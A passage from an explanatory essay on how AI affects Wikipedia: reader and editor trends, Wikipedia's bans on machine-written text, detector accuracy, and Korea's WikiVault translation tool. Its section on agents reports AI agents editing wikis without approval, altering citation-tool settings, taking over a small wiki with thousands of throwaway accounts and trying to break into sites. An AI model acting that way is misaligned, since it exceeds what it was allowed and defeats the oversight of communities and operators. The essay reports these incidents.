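The newer estimate has weaknesses too. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also compared English with Japanese articles over a shorter period and found a fall of 16.5%, which they treat as evidence only of the direction. They tested how far the trends could diverge for other reasons before the result became inconclusive. The margin was fairly narrow, since the result held only while the divergence stayed below about 40% of the largest change they had seen before May 2024 for German, and 35% for French.

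A loss of 5% of search visits would have cut English Wikipedia's total human traffic by only about 2%, since search supplies roughly 40% of it. The full effect is probably larger, because readers who don't arrive from search also can't click through to a second article. The estimate also averages over many searches for which Google showed no summary and many readers outside the United States. The data end in December 2024, soon after Google extended the summaries to more than 100 countries, so we can't use them to determine how much of the steeper decline in 2026 is due to AI.

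### Articles that ChatGPT could imitate

ChatGPT became available in most of the world on the same day, 30 November 2022, which makes it harder to compare places that had it with places that didn't. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, compared articles instead. They gave GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, the titles of 2,206 popular articles created since January 2020 and asked it to write an encyclopedia entry for each. They then used software to score how similar each entry was in meaning to the real article. If ChatGPT was replacing Wikipedia, the articles it could imitate well should have lost the most readers.

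Views fell more for articles the AI model imitated well than for those it imitated badly. In the first six months after an article's creation, the difference was about 29,000 views a month. Edits also fell by about seven more a month, but that difference could be due to chance. For older articles, the effect on edits was close to zero.

The fall in views was relative. Views of the articles that GPT-3.5 imitated well barely changed after ChatGPT appeared, while views of the others rose. GPT-3.5 had learned from text that ended in September 2021, so the articles it imitated badly probably included many about later events, which may have gained readers because they were in the news. Lyu and colleagues show that views of the two groups moved together before ChatGPT appeared, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

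### Whether editors and donors follow the readers

If losing readers soon led to losing editors, editor numbers should have dropped in the languages where people could use ChatGPT. Reeves, Yin and Simperl (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement*, compared editor numbers before and after ChatGPT's launch and found a significant difference in only five languages. ChatGPT was available for two of them, Arabic and Italian, and unavailable for Russian, Uzbek and Vietnamese. Because the differences appeared at least as often where ChatGPT was unavailable, they probably had another cause.

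Henner reports that new registrations fell by 36%, from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025. Page views fell by only 9% in those years, so registrations per page view fell by about 30%. Most of the decline must therefore come from something other than a smaller audience. One possible cause is the shift to phones, where editing is more awkward. Mobile devices accounted for 62% of traffic in 2016 and 74% in 2025.

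Henner also reports that the number of edits rose by 37% over the same years and concludes that fewer people are working harder. He may be right, but these figures aren't enough to show it. Many people register without ever editing, and the most active editors may have registered years ago. Bots make nearly 40% of all edits, according to Seets and colleagues. Problems can also increase the number of edits, as when editors have to remove machine-written text.

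The best evidence that an audience motivates editors comes from October 2005, when the Chinese government blocked Wikipedia. Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu studied editors of the Chinese edition who lived outside the mainland and could still edit freely, and found that their contributions fell by about 43% on average. The block suddenly removed fellow editors as well as readers, so a gradual loss of anonymous readers to chatbots would probably discourage editors less. But the study does show that volunteers can lose interest when their audience disappears.

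Donations have held up so far. The Foundation's total revenue was about $180 million in the financial year 2022–23, and figures that Tarkowski and Valdelli give for 2024–25 imply around $200 million. But revenue is a poor early warning of readers leaving, because larger gifts and email appeals can make up for fewer people seeing the donation banners, at least for a while.

### Twenty-five years of English Wikipedia

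Besides writing articles, editors discuss changes, advise newcomers and argue about rules. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) studied how this work changed on the English Wikipedia between January 2001 and July 2025. They sorted edits by type of page and counted policies, guidelines and requests for comment as governance pages.

| Kind of page | Fall in monthly edits since the peak | Fall in monthly editors | Change in edits, relative to articles, when ChatGPT appeared |
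|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 55% | 69% | Comparison group |
| Discussion of articles | 45% | 75% | Up 11% |
| Messages between editors | 77% | 73% | No clear change |
| Governance | 68% | 70% | Down 22% |
| Discussion of governance | 78% | 78% | Down 25% |

Editing peaked around 2007, so most of this decline has nothing to do with AI. The decline doesn't necessarily contradict the rise in edits that Henner found, because that count starts in 2016 and covers more than the English Wikipedia.

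The fall in governance work matters because the people who do it decide what everyone else may add. At the peak, 9.7% of active editors edited governance pages in a given month, and 7% joined the discussions about them. By June 2025, those shares had fallen to 3.5% and 0.8%. The paper's abstract says that a shrinking core of editors does a growing share of this work, but the detailed results are more mixed. The most active 1% of editors made a growing share of edits on every kind of page except the governance pages themselves, so the concentration of governance work is clearest in the discussions about those pages.

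The paper's total for all edits to the English Wikipedia is almost certainly wrong. It is about four times what the whole of Wikipedia would have received if people and bots had edited it for 25 years at the 2024 rate of 5.7 edits a second. The percentages would still be correct if the error comes from counting every edit several times, but not if it affects some years or kinds of page more than others. Until someone explains the total, it is safer to rely on the direction of these trends than on their exact size.

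The last column of the table comes from another difference-in-differences comparison, with article edits as the control group, so we can't tell from the study whether ChatGPT reduced the editing of articles. If editors made 100 edits to articles and 50 to governance pages each minute before ChatGPT, and 120 and 47 afterwards, governance edits would be down by 22% relative to articles, even though they had fallen by only 6%. The same 22% would appear if article edits had stayed at 100 and governance edits had dropped to 39, or if both had collapsed and governance edits had collapsed further.

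Reeves and colleagues found no lasting change in the trends after the initial drop. This doesn't mean governance work recovered, because activity that drops and then resumes its old trend stays below the level it would otherwise have reached. The study also can't establish what caused the drop, because the effects of anything else that happened on Wikipedia around December 2022 would appear at the same point in the data.

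### Why Stack Overflow fell faster

Stack Overflow has declined far more than Wikipedia. At its peak, users asked more than 200,000 questions a month. Tarkowski and Valdelli report that by early 2025 the number had dropped by over 75%, to a level last seen around the site's launch in 2008. They say Wikipedia will decline the same way if nobody acts.

ChatGPT caused part of the fall. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had little access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these other sites. Experienced users cut back about as much as beginners, and the votes on posts didn't change much. So ChatGPT was replacing good questions and answers as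 well as repetitive ones.

Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen also found a decline on Stack Overflow, but none in comparable communities on Reddit. They suggest that social ties protected Reddit, since people go there partly to socialize.

Stack Overflow was unusually exposed to competition from chatbots. The UCLA Anderson Review, a business school's research magazine, points out that a chatbot could replace the site's whole function, and that its users were the kind of people who try new software early. A more basic difference from Wikipedia is that asking a question on Stack Overflow adds to the site's content. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead, the site has one fewer question, and nobody can write an answer there for others to find later. When a reader asks a chatbot about a railway station, the Wikipedia article loses nothing, and an editor can still improve it without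 waiting for anyone to ask.

This makes a sudden collapse of Wikipedia less likely but a slow one harder to see, because an article that nobody maintains looks the same as it did last year. If the station closes and no editor updates the page, the traffic figures won't show that the page is out of date, and a chatbot may go on telling people to catch a train there.

### What to watch

Page views are still useful if the same filter covers both periods. Visits from search engines, sorted by country and language, would show more clearly where AI summaries are drawing readers away. Neither measure reveals much about volunteers, and even the number of active editors depends heavily on how "active" is defined. Seets and colleagues count more than 600,000 people who edited some Wikipedia in the past 30 days, 45% of them on the English edition. That is about 270,000 people, of whom only about 40,000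 make five or more edits a month.

*Wikipedia Community Health Dashboards* (Denina, Aliprandi and colleagues, 2026) presents a free website with better measures, updated every month for each language edition. One is retention, the percentage of new editors who make at least one edit 60 days or more after their first. Another is stability, which counts active editors by how many months in a row they have been active. A third groups very active editors by when they made their first edit, which shows whether newcomers are replacing the people who leave. If registrations fall but retention rises, an edition may be losing only people who would not have stayed.

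The dashboards also track administrators. In the German edition, 142 of the 168 grants of administrator rights in the data went to people who had joined by 2010, a problem that could not be seen in its traffic figures. Denina and colleagues contrast this with the Italian edition, where newer editors make up a steadily growing share of the very active group. An edition like the German one could work well for years and then lose many of its administrators within a short time.

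The last step, from fewer editors to less checking, matters most for models and has the least evidence. Even the 25-year study didn't examine accuracy. A steward could start by measuring how long damaging edits stay up, with separate figures for those reverted by bots and by volunteers, because fast bots would otherwise hide a growing delay in the cases that need a person. This measure misses errors that nobody finds, so the steward would also need to check a random sample of articles against their sources every year, including short and seldom-read ones.

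## Screening out machine-written contributions

Checking can fall behind even if no volunteers leave, because chatbots give them more to check. A chatbot can write an article about a railway station, with ten citations, in under a minute. If an editor needs five minutes to find each source and see whether it supports the text, checking that article takes 50 minutes. If someone generates twenty such articles in an evening, other people need about 17 hours to check them.

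Wikipedia's page on large language models describes an "informal social contract" under which contributors put enough effort into their work that nobody else has to clean up after them. People who paste in chatbot text break that contract, and may not realise it because the text already looks finished.

### A cleanup group and its list of signs

In December 2023, editors of the English Wikipedia started WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group that looks for machine-written text and repairs or removes it. More than 200 volunteers had signed up by early 2026, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*.

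Editors also wrote a guide to the signs of AI writing. *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* lists some of them, including many em dashes, overuse of "moreover", promotional words such as "breathtaking", and curly quotation marks where most people type straight ones. None of these proves much by itself. Word processors also produce curly quotation marks, and people were writing promotional articles about their own companies long before ChatGPT. The guide is also public, so anyone can paste it into a chatbot and ask for an article that avoids every sign it lists. It is more useful for choosing which pages to check first than for deciding what to delete.

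### Deletion without the usual week

Deleting a Wikipedia article normally takes a seven-day discussion, but someone can generate one with AI in a minute. In August 2025, editors of the English Wikipedia agreed that administrators could delete some machine-written pages immediately.

A page qualifies for speedy deletion if it still contains words that the chatbot addressed to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", or if it cites papers that plainly don't exist or have nothing to do with the subject. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* gives the example of beetle research cited in a computer science article. Stylistic signs like those in the guide are not enough to qualify a page.

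Wikipedia's rapid deletion criteria for machine-written text cover only pages that a chatbot wrote and nobody checked, and administrators need solid evidence before they delete one. According to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*, the editors who drafted the criteria reasoned that a leftover chatbot phrase shows that the submitter didn't proofread the text. But a submitter can delete the phrase and still check nothing else. The criteria also apply only to whole pages, so they don't cover a machine-written paragraph in an old article.

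Wikipedia editors adopted a short guideline on 24 November 2025 that left the same gap. Willison (2025) quotes its main sentence, which states that large language models "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch". The guideline didn't prohibit using a chatbot to double the length of an existing article.

### The rule of March 2026

404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a remark that "editors were being overwhelmed" by reports about AI text. On 20 March 2026, editors replaced the short guideline with a much broader one proposed by Ilyas Lebleu, the founder of the cleanup group.

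Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models bars editors from using a model to generate or rewrite content in new or existing articles, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and may accept some of them after review, as long as the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate an article from another language edition, under separate rules.

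The copyediting exception comes with a warning that a model can go beyond the request and change what the text means. Suppose a source says a station probably opened in 1887, and an editor asks a chatbot to tighten the article's sentence about it. If the chatbot drops "probably", the new sentence reads better, but the source no longer supports it.

The guideline also protects people whose natural style resembles a chatbot's. Editors can remove an unsupported paragraph without deciding who or what wrote it, but to sanction the person who added it, such as with a block, they need more evidence than style. That evidence could be a leftover chatbot phrase or a run of invented references. Editors should also look at the person's recent edits and at whether the text complies with the core content policies.

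Editors supported the change by 40 to 2, according to an extract from 404 Media's report in The Living Library. About 40,000 people regularly edit the English Wikipedia, so only about one in a thousand of them took part in a decision that applies to them all.

### Banning a method or judging the result

In *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, Adair (2026) asked experienced editors about the rule, and they mostly welcomed it. Hannah Clover, the 2024 Wikimedian of the Year, liked that it was simple and clear. An influential editor who goes by Barkeep49 thought it important that humans write the content, and hoped readers would come to see the advantages. David Lovett, who writes a newsletter about Wikipedia, liked the spirit of the rule but didn't think it was strict enough.

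The opposite worry is that a ban throws away good work. In 2023, editors considered a ban too harsh because some of them found chatbots useful. This objection is stronger now that chatbots have improved a lot. A retired engineer who has a chatbot draft a paragraph on signalling, then checks every line against the sources, improves the encyclopedia but breaks its rules. The AI rules don't stop a careless person from writing a worse paragraph by hand.

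The best reply is that a ban can save editors time. Another editor looking at the engineer's paragraph can't see the hours of checking behind it, so it looks the same as one that somebody pasted in unread. Editors who judge only the result have to check both paragraphs in full, whereas under a ban they can stop as soon as they know that a chatbot wrote the text. This saves time only if they can recognise machine-written text quickly and reliably, so the case for a ban depends heavily on how well they can do that.

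As of June 2026, the English Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets editors act without deciding whether each paragraph is machine-written. Once they have established that someone has a history of using AI, they may assume that a series of that person's contributions breaks the rules. They can then undo those edits without reviewing them, and can nominate pages that the person wrote more or less alone for a special deletion process. Anyone who wants to keep the material can check its sources, rewrite it where necessary and put it back.

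This shifts the 17 hours of checking from the people who object to the text to the people who want it. Some accurate text will be lost, probably most often on obscure subjects, where nobody else cares enough to save it.

### The German and Spanish rules

The German edition acted first. In a vote that ended on 15 February 2026, its editors decided by 208 to 108 to ban posting text generated or edited with a large language model, on discussion pages as well as in articles. Some opponents argued that such a sweeping change should need a two-thirds majority, which would have required 211 of the 316 votes.

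The German and English Wikipedias now have very similar rules on machine-written text. The Decoder contrasted the German ban with a softer approach on the English Wikipedia, but that difference lasted only about five weeks. Both rules allow translations from other editions if the editor checks them. The German exception for corrections covers only spelling and grammar, so it is a little narrower than the English exception for refinements. German editors may use AI for research if they evaluate the material themselves, but they may not cite outside texts that are recognisably machine-written.

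Editors of English Wikipedia also restrict AI on discussion pages, according to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a 2025 review by Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains students and academics to edit Wikipedia. The restriction is easy to defend, because someone who can generate a new argument every ten seconds can wear down an opponent who has to read them all.

Germany's editors were equally cautious about accusations. They can permanently block repeat offenders, but only if the evidence is very clear. Critics replied that no detection method is good enough to provide such evidence, so the ban would lead to endless arguments about suspected violations. The German edition also has its own quick deletion rule for clear cases, a software filter that flags suspicious edits, and volunteers who check details such as ISBN numbers, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative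 AI* (2026).

The Spanish edition also bars editors from using models to create or expand articles, but without the detailed exceptions for copyediting and translation, according to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use*. Korean editors, by contrast, have used an AI tool to help create articles since April 2025. A member of the edition in Kannada, a language of southern India, told Wikimedia Deutschland that AI-assisted writing was a "game changer", but warned that checking the facts takes a lot of time. Such help is more useful to an edition with few articles and few writers, though its errors are also more likely to go unnoticed there because fewer people are checking.

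### How much new text is machine-written

For the best-known estimate, Creston Brooks, Samuel Eggert and Denis Peskoff ran detection software over about 3,000 articles added to the English Wikipedia in August 2024, and it flagged about 5% of them. They had set the software so that it would wrongly flag only 1% of articles written before ChatGPT.

The percentage of articles that a detector flags can differ from the percentage that a chatbot wrote, because the detector will flag some human writing by mistake and miss some machine writing. The first error raises the figure and the second lowers it. If this detector caught 80% of machine-written articles, the two errors would almost exactly cancel out, and the true share would be about 5%, the same as the flagged share. If it caught only half, the true share would be about 8%.

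A newer figure comes from Wiki Education, where a detector flagged 178 of the 3,078 new articles (5.8%) that course participants had written since 2022. That period includes most of a year before ChatGPT existed, so the share was probably higher in later years. These writers also had training and supervision, unlike most newcomers to Wikipedia. In the first half of 2025, the organisation's staff found a growing number of articles with signs of chatbot use, such as misplaced bold text and bulleted lists, though they didn't consider every use a problem.

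Both figures cover only new articles, so they leave out machine-written paragraphs in old ones. They also predate the bans, which may have reduced chatbot use or just led people to hide it. A language edition could track machine-written text by running the same detector every month on a random sample of new text, and on a sample from before 2022 to measure how often it flags human writing by mistake. Even a detector too unreliable to judge a single article can show whether the total is rising, as long as its error rates stay about the same.

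### How detectors do on real editing jobs

Some detectors measure how predictable each word is, because language models tend to choose likely words. Others learn from examples that people have labelled as human or machine writing. Either way, the software scores the text and flags it as machine-written if the score is above a threshold.

Researchers have usually tested detectors on an easy case, whole articles that a chatbot wrote from only a title. Editors often give chatbots narrower jobs. In *TSM-Bench*, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) therefore had six language models write opening paragraphs, continue paragraphs that a person had started, summarise articles, and rewrite biased passages in neutral language. They gave the models source material or examples, as a careful editor might. For each job, they compared the results with human-written text in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese.

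Four popular detectors were more than 93% accurate on whole articles that GPT-4o had written from a title. On narrower tasks, their accuracy fell to between 47% and 73%. Humans had written half of the texts, so random guessing would have been about 50% accurate.

Detectors did much better when the researchers trained them on examples of the same job. The table gives average accuracy on English text.

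| Editing job | Detectors trained on that job | Detectors without such training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the opening paragraph of a section | 87% | 54–63% |
| Continuing a person's paragraph | 85% | 51–55% |
| Summarising an article | 91% | 58–65% |
| Making a biased paragraph neutral | 80% | 56–62% |
| Making a biased sentence neutral | 64% | 52–57% |

Machine writing is hard to detect in a single sentence because there is so little text to analyze, especially when most of the words are still the original writer's. It will therefore be hard for software to distinguish a permitted copyedit from a forbidden rewrite.

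Quaremba and colleagues also found that a detector they trained on whole generated articles relied heavily on formatting, such as the symbols that mark a section heading. It was nearly perfect on other articles of that kind but never scored above about 73% on the narrower English tasks. Detectors trained on the narrower tasks did well on whole articles, but a detector trained on a single narrower task usually did badly on the others. The researchers recommend training on a mixture.

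The test included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are old by late-2026 standards, so the exact percentages may not apply to current chatbots. The test also left out translation. But the gap between easy and realistic cases is so large that any advertised accuracy is suspect unless the seller explains what kind of text it was measured on.

### Whom a good detector accuses

Even a much better detector would lead to some false accusations, and their number depends on how common machine-written text is. If a chatbot wrote 50 of 1,000 new pages, a detector that catches 80% of machine-written pages would flag 40 of them. If it also flagged 1% of the 950 pages written by people, about 10 people would be falsely accused. About four in five flags would then be correct.

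Now suppose the ban works, and only 10 of the next 1,000 pages are machine-written. The same detector catches 8 of them and again wrongly flags about 10 human-written pages, because there are still nearly 1,000 of those. More than half of its flags are now wrong. An administrator who got used to trusting the detector in the first case would now block more innocent people than guilty ones.

Test results suggest that the false-alarm rate would be far higher than 1%. The best detector for opening paragraphs in English was 89% accurate. If it is wrong equally often about human and machine writing, it would catch about 45 of 50 machine-written pages and wrongly flag about 105 of 950 human-written ones, so about seven in ten accusations would be false. Raising the threshold for flagging a page would reduce false accusations, but the detector would miss more machine-written pages.

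Checking several pages by the same person helps somewhat. If a detector has a 1% false-alarm rate and its mistakes are independent, an honest editor who writes ten articles has only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of getting three or more flags. But the mistakes probably aren't independent. If the detector flags someone for writing stiff, regular prose, perhaps in their second language, it will tend to make the same mistake about everything they write. An administrator who reads repeated flags as a history of AI use could then remove years of that person's work. This is a good reason to require evidence other than style, particularly before a presumptive removal.

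Acting on weak evidence is less dangerous when mistakes have minor consequences. In September 2026 the English Wikipedia switched on a feature that warns people when they paste in text containing hidden data from a major chatbot, and the other language editions got it in October. Someone who sees the warning by mistake loses a few seconds. English Wikipedia also has filters that flag edits with possible AI text or AI-supplied citations. If a volunteer checks a flagged edit and finds that it is sound and well sourced, the volunteer has lost some time, but the person who wrote it hasn't been harmed.

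### Agents that edit by themselves

So far, a person has at least had to paste in the machine-written text. An AI agent is a model that can carry out a task of many steps with little or no supervision, such as finding a subject, writing an article and posting it. Lebleu told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day."

In early March 2026, editors of the English Wikipedia found an account called TomWikiAssist that had created several articles and edited others. One was about Constitutional AI, a method for training models, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. Editors blocked the account as an unapproved bot. Wikipedia has long required people who run bots to disclose them and get approval first, so editors didn't need to use the new guideline or judge the articles' quality.

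Posts protesting the block then appeared on the agent's blog. They attracted a lot of attention because the agent seemed to be complaining on its own, but Gizmodo reported that Bryan Jacobs, who ran the agent, admitted he "might have suggested" that it write about the episode. He also called the ban an overreaction. The case is better evidence that one person can run an unapproved bot with very little effort than that agents have begun to act on their own wishes.

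A larger incident involved agents that the Wikimedia Foundation believes OpenAI was running. The Foundation published the results of an investigation into them on 5 October 2026, in a statement by Selena Deckelmann that Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes at length. The agents had edited some of the Foundation's wikis without seeking approval. Almost all of the edits were tests in "sandboxes", practice areas that ordinary readers don't see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, and the Foundation considers these potentially malicious. It found no sign that the agents had compromised its systems or data.

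None of those edits put a false statement in front of general readers, so they did no known damage to Wikipedia's accuracy. The difficulty of finding out who was responsible is more worrying. The Foundation complained about the effort it took to investigate and attribute the activity, and its statement still presents OpenAI's role as a belief rather than a certainty. Volunteers trying to trace a suspicious account have much less to work with than the Foundation, which has engineers and a security team.

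The Foundation began looking after reports that AI agents had tried to break into other websites and online services. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's agents had also taken over DseWiki, a small German-language programming wiki unrelated to the German Wikipedia. OpenAI confirmed that incident only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). TechSpot reports that researchers catalogued 14,666 edits there under 3,103 agent names between 11 May and 2 July, or about 280 edits a day but fewer than five per name. Wikipedia's usual remedies, from polite warnings to presumptive removal, depend on being able to examine an account's history, so they would work badly against thousands of names that are each used for a few edits and then dropped.

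### Limiting how much each person can submit

arXiv, the archive of research papers, has tried a rule that doesn't depend on recognising AI at all. Since 1 October 2026 each person may submit no more than two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, the announcement of the limit, arXiv described it as a stopgap in response to AI. Submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

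Moderators can enforce a limit like this by counting submissions, without accusing anyone. But it also delays the honest researcher who finishes three papers in a month, and it doesn't stop a thin paper from someone who submits only one. *Times Higher Education* reported in November that submissions rose another 4% in October, to 42,152. One month is limited evidence, and the number might have been higher without the limit. Still, the rise suggests that much of the growth comes from more people submitting, or from co-authors taking turns, rather than from a few people submitting constantly.

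Such a limit would be harder to enforce on Wikipedia, because anyone can open another account in a minute. The English edition already requires new accounts to wait four days and make ten edits before they can publish an article directly. An agent that averages five edits per account would not meet that requirement unless its operator knew the rule and had it make a few minor edits first.

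## Choosing which AI tools editors may use

The editors of a language edition can also decide, for each job, whether to forbid AI tools, tolerate whatever chatbots people already use, or build their own tool.

The English edition's rule of March 2026 forbids editors from using models for most writing. Tolerating chatbots takes no effort at first, but an article's history doesn't show which edits people made with a chatbot, so nobody can later find them all or work out how many were wrong. Building a tool takes money and programmers, but it lets the community record how people use it and limit how much they produce with it.

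The best choice can vary by task. A model that points out possible mistakes gives editors quite different work from one that writes articles.

### Checking before writing

In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation published a strategy for its own AI spending that puts moderation tools ahead of tools that generate content. According to The Decoder's *Generative AI will help Wikipedia editors moderate, translate, and onboard newcomers*, the Foundation reasoned that new text "will overwhelm the capacity of the editors" if content generation comes first. It left open changing the order later.

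Suppose the editors of a small edition write 90 articles a week and can check 100. A tool that doubles their writing to 180 articles leaves 80 unchecked each week, or more than 4,000 after a year. If the edition first gets a tool that doubles checking, the editors can check 200 articles a week, which is enough to cover all 180.

The Foundation considered two other strategies, according to Data Phoenix's *The Wikimedia Foundation's AI strategy focuses on supporting rather than replacing editors*. It considered continuing to use AI only incidentally, but thought this would leave editors overloaded with convincing AI-generated text from other people. It also considered investing mainly in AI-assisted writing, but rejected this because of the models' errors and biases, and because volunteers might become discouraged.

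The Foundation's announcement, quoted in The Living Library, lists four areas for investment: automating tedious work for the people who patrol edits, making information easier to find, translating and adapting common topics, and mentoring newcomers. Translation fits awkwardly with putting moderation first, because each translated article is new text that somebody has to check.

One editor's experiment shows why checking is a safer place to start. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* (Bjork-James, 2026) describes how Tilman Bayer asked GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model from 2025, to look for errors in each day's featured article, one of Wikipedia's best. Over a month, the model flagged 56 possible errors, and Bayer confirmed 38 of them. The other 18 took some of his time but put nothing false into the encyclopedia. The experiment didn't measure how many errors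 the model missed.

### The halted trial of article summaries

On 2 June 2025 the Foundation announced a two-week, opt-in trial of machine-written summaries at the top of articles on Wikipedia's mobile site. It wanted the summaries to help readers who find some articles too difficult. Dozens of editors objected, and the Foundation paused the trial within days. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* quotes one editor who feared "immediate and irreversible harm" to readers and to Wikipedia's reputation.

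Another editor, also quoted by 404 Media, argued that human editors correct one another's mistakes and biases, while the summaries would have given the most prominent spot on the page to a single AI model with known faults, and nobody else would have had editorial control. This objection would still apply if the model made fewer mistakes than people do.

The Foundation had some evidence that readers liked the summaries. The Signpost (2025), English Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, reported that in an earlier experiment about 75 of 101 responses to the question "Was this useful?" were yes. But editors who checked the summaries found inaccuracies and promotional wording. Readers may have found the summaries useful despite these problems, because someone who needs a simpler explanation usually can't tell whether it is correct.

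A project manager at the Foundation admitted that it could have introduced the idea better and promised not to bring in summaries without a way for editors to moderate them. Moderation would address the objection about control, but it would create a lot of work, because editors would have to check each article's summary and recheck it after any important change to the article.

### How WikiVault works

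Korean Wikipedia has done the most to build its own tool. One of its editors told Song and colleagues that the Korean edition has about 10% as many articles as the English edition but only about 2.5% as many active contributors, or about four times as many articles per contributor. Sources in Korean are fairly scarce, so editors rely heavily on translating English articles. The Foundation has offered a translation tool since 2014, but Korean editors found its translations poor and said it worked badly with features that differ between editions.

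A Korean editor therefore developed WikiVault, with money and testing from Wikimedia Korea, and released it in spring 2025. To translate, an editor picks an English article or part of one. The software tidies the markup, which is the code for things like links, citations and fact boxes, and looks for Korean equivalents of the links and boxes. A language model then translates the text into the plain style that Korean encyclopedias use, and the software repairs any markup that is still broken. The editor sees the English and Korean versions side by side, makes corrections and publishes the result.

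WikiVault can also draft an article from a short description, though translation accounted for about 99% of the tool's use. It searches Google, writes a few paragraphs from what it finds and formats the citations. One editor tried this for *gochujang-jjigae*, a stew made with chilli paste. The sources were blogs and columns, which Wikipedia doesn't accept, so the editor had to find new ones.

Editors have to turn WikiVault on in their settings, a step its makers added because they feared a flood of articles. Users see a notice that they must review the translation. The software also adds a "wikivault" tag to each edit in the article's history because Wikimedia Korea wanted to track these edits. People can avoid the tag, but most edits have it.

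The makers didn't announce the tool to the whole community until people could try it. One said that debating AI in the abstract would have been exhausting, and that they could take the tool down if the response was bad. Korean Wikipedia's rules allowed this because optional tools of this kind don't need advance approval. Waiting spared the makers a fight like the one over the summaries, but it also meant that most editors had no say until the tool was in use.

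### What 55 editors produced

Song and colleagues used the tags to measure WikiVault's output over nearly ten months, from May 2025 to February 2026.

| Measure | All of Korean Wikipedia | With WikiVault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors | 49,080 | 55 | 0.11% |
| Edits | 1,513,717 | 9,566 | 0.63% |
| New articles | 68,642 | 7,607 | 11.1% |
| Content added | 814 million bytes | 220 million bytes | 27.0% |

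The average WikiVault edit added about 23,000 bytes, while other edits added about 400. Nearly 80% of WikiVault's users had made more than 1,000 edits before first trying it, so it mostly helped experienced editors do more.

It also helped a few beginners, one of whom said he might have given up on Wikipedia without it. But Moyan Zhou, Soobin Cho and Loren Terveen, whose 2025 study Song and colleagues summarise, found that AI assistants make a complicated job look easy to newcomers, who must then judge whether the result meets Wikipedia's standards, which takes experience. They called this a "paradox of participation".

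Song and colleagues also report that pages edited with WikiVault received 36.6% of all page views. That figure is doubtful because their total of 8.8 million views averages only about nine per article over the whole period.

Editors may choose to translate subjects that would have had long articles anyway. To allow for this, the researchers paired 4,360 new WikiVault articles with articles that editors had created without the tool. Both articles in a pair dated from the same week, covered the same broad topic and had an English counterpart. The WikiVault articles were 68% longer at first and still 65% longer twelve weeks later.

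So much of the text may have survived only because nobody looked at it closely. In the week of their creation, the WikiVault articles were 13.6 percentage points more likely than the others to have something removed. A week later they were about two points less likely to receive any edit from a person, and after that there was little difference. Editors had about two-thirds more text to check in these articles but didn't edit them noticeably more often. By the twelfth week the articles had about half as many readers as the others, so fewer people were likely to notice a mistake.

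For articles that already existed, the researchers matched 1,767 pairs, this time also using each article's length, views and edits over the previous four weeks. In the week after a WikiVault edit, an article was 8.2 percentage points more likely to receive another edit from a person. By the fourth week, the difference had shrunk to about one point, which could have been chance. Some of these edits may have come from translators fixing their own work, so they don't necessarily show that a second person checked the work. The study didn't measure accuracy.

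### The growing queue of translations

WikiVault's users differed widely in how they reviewed its translations. One compared the English article, the WikiVault translation and a Google translation before deciding what to write. Another usually published the translation immediately and planned to read it properly later.

The tool was producing almost 180 new articles a week. If a proper review takes half an hour, reviewing them all would take about 90 hours a week. One editor told the researchers that 3,366 articles were waiting in the category for unreviewed translations. Editors created a separate category for WikiVault articles and formed a team to work through them, but the backlog persisted.

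An editor who valued the tool feared that others would propose banning AI altogether, and suggested limiting how much each person could translate per day. After a public discussion, the community introduced a daily limit on 23 February 2026. The researchers' data end that day, so we don't know whether the limit reduced the backlog.

The Foundation had predicted this problem, and a tool with only about 20 users in a typical month caused it. The Korean editors could at least see the problem developing, because they could count the tagged articles. If the same people had used ordinary chatbots, the edition might have had just as many unreviewed translations without anyone knowing.

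### English judgments in Korean articles

A translated article also carries over decisions that English editors made about what to include and how to describe it. One Korean editor said that describing an athlete with phrases such as "one of the world's best" breaks the Korean edition's neutrality policy, even with a source. The same editor had to correct Central Asian names that had reached English through Russian. Another thought the English article on Malaysia was well written but might not cover what Korean readers need to know.

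After WikiVault arrived, one editor saw more colleagues treating the English edition's style and fact boxes as correct. Some also trusted its references without reading them, partly because the books were hard to get in Korea. One said of the English sources, "Ultimately, you have to trust it."

Translated articles can mislead AI models because two language editions can look like two independent sources. If the English article on a station gives the wrong opening date and an editor translates it into Korean, both articles will contain the same wrong date and the same footnote. A chatbot that finds both may treat the second as confirmation, although nobody has checked the date again.

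Korean editors responded by working more on subjects that the English edition covers badly. One travelled to the historic cities of Gongju and Buyeo to photograph local sites and gather material, and the community held an event for writing local content. An editor noticed that articles now often needed something distinctively Korean to win the highest quality rating. The amount of text that editors added to articles with no English counterpart stayed fairly steady after WikiVault's release, so translation doesn't seem to have displaced that work so far.

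### How far the Korean example applies elsewhere

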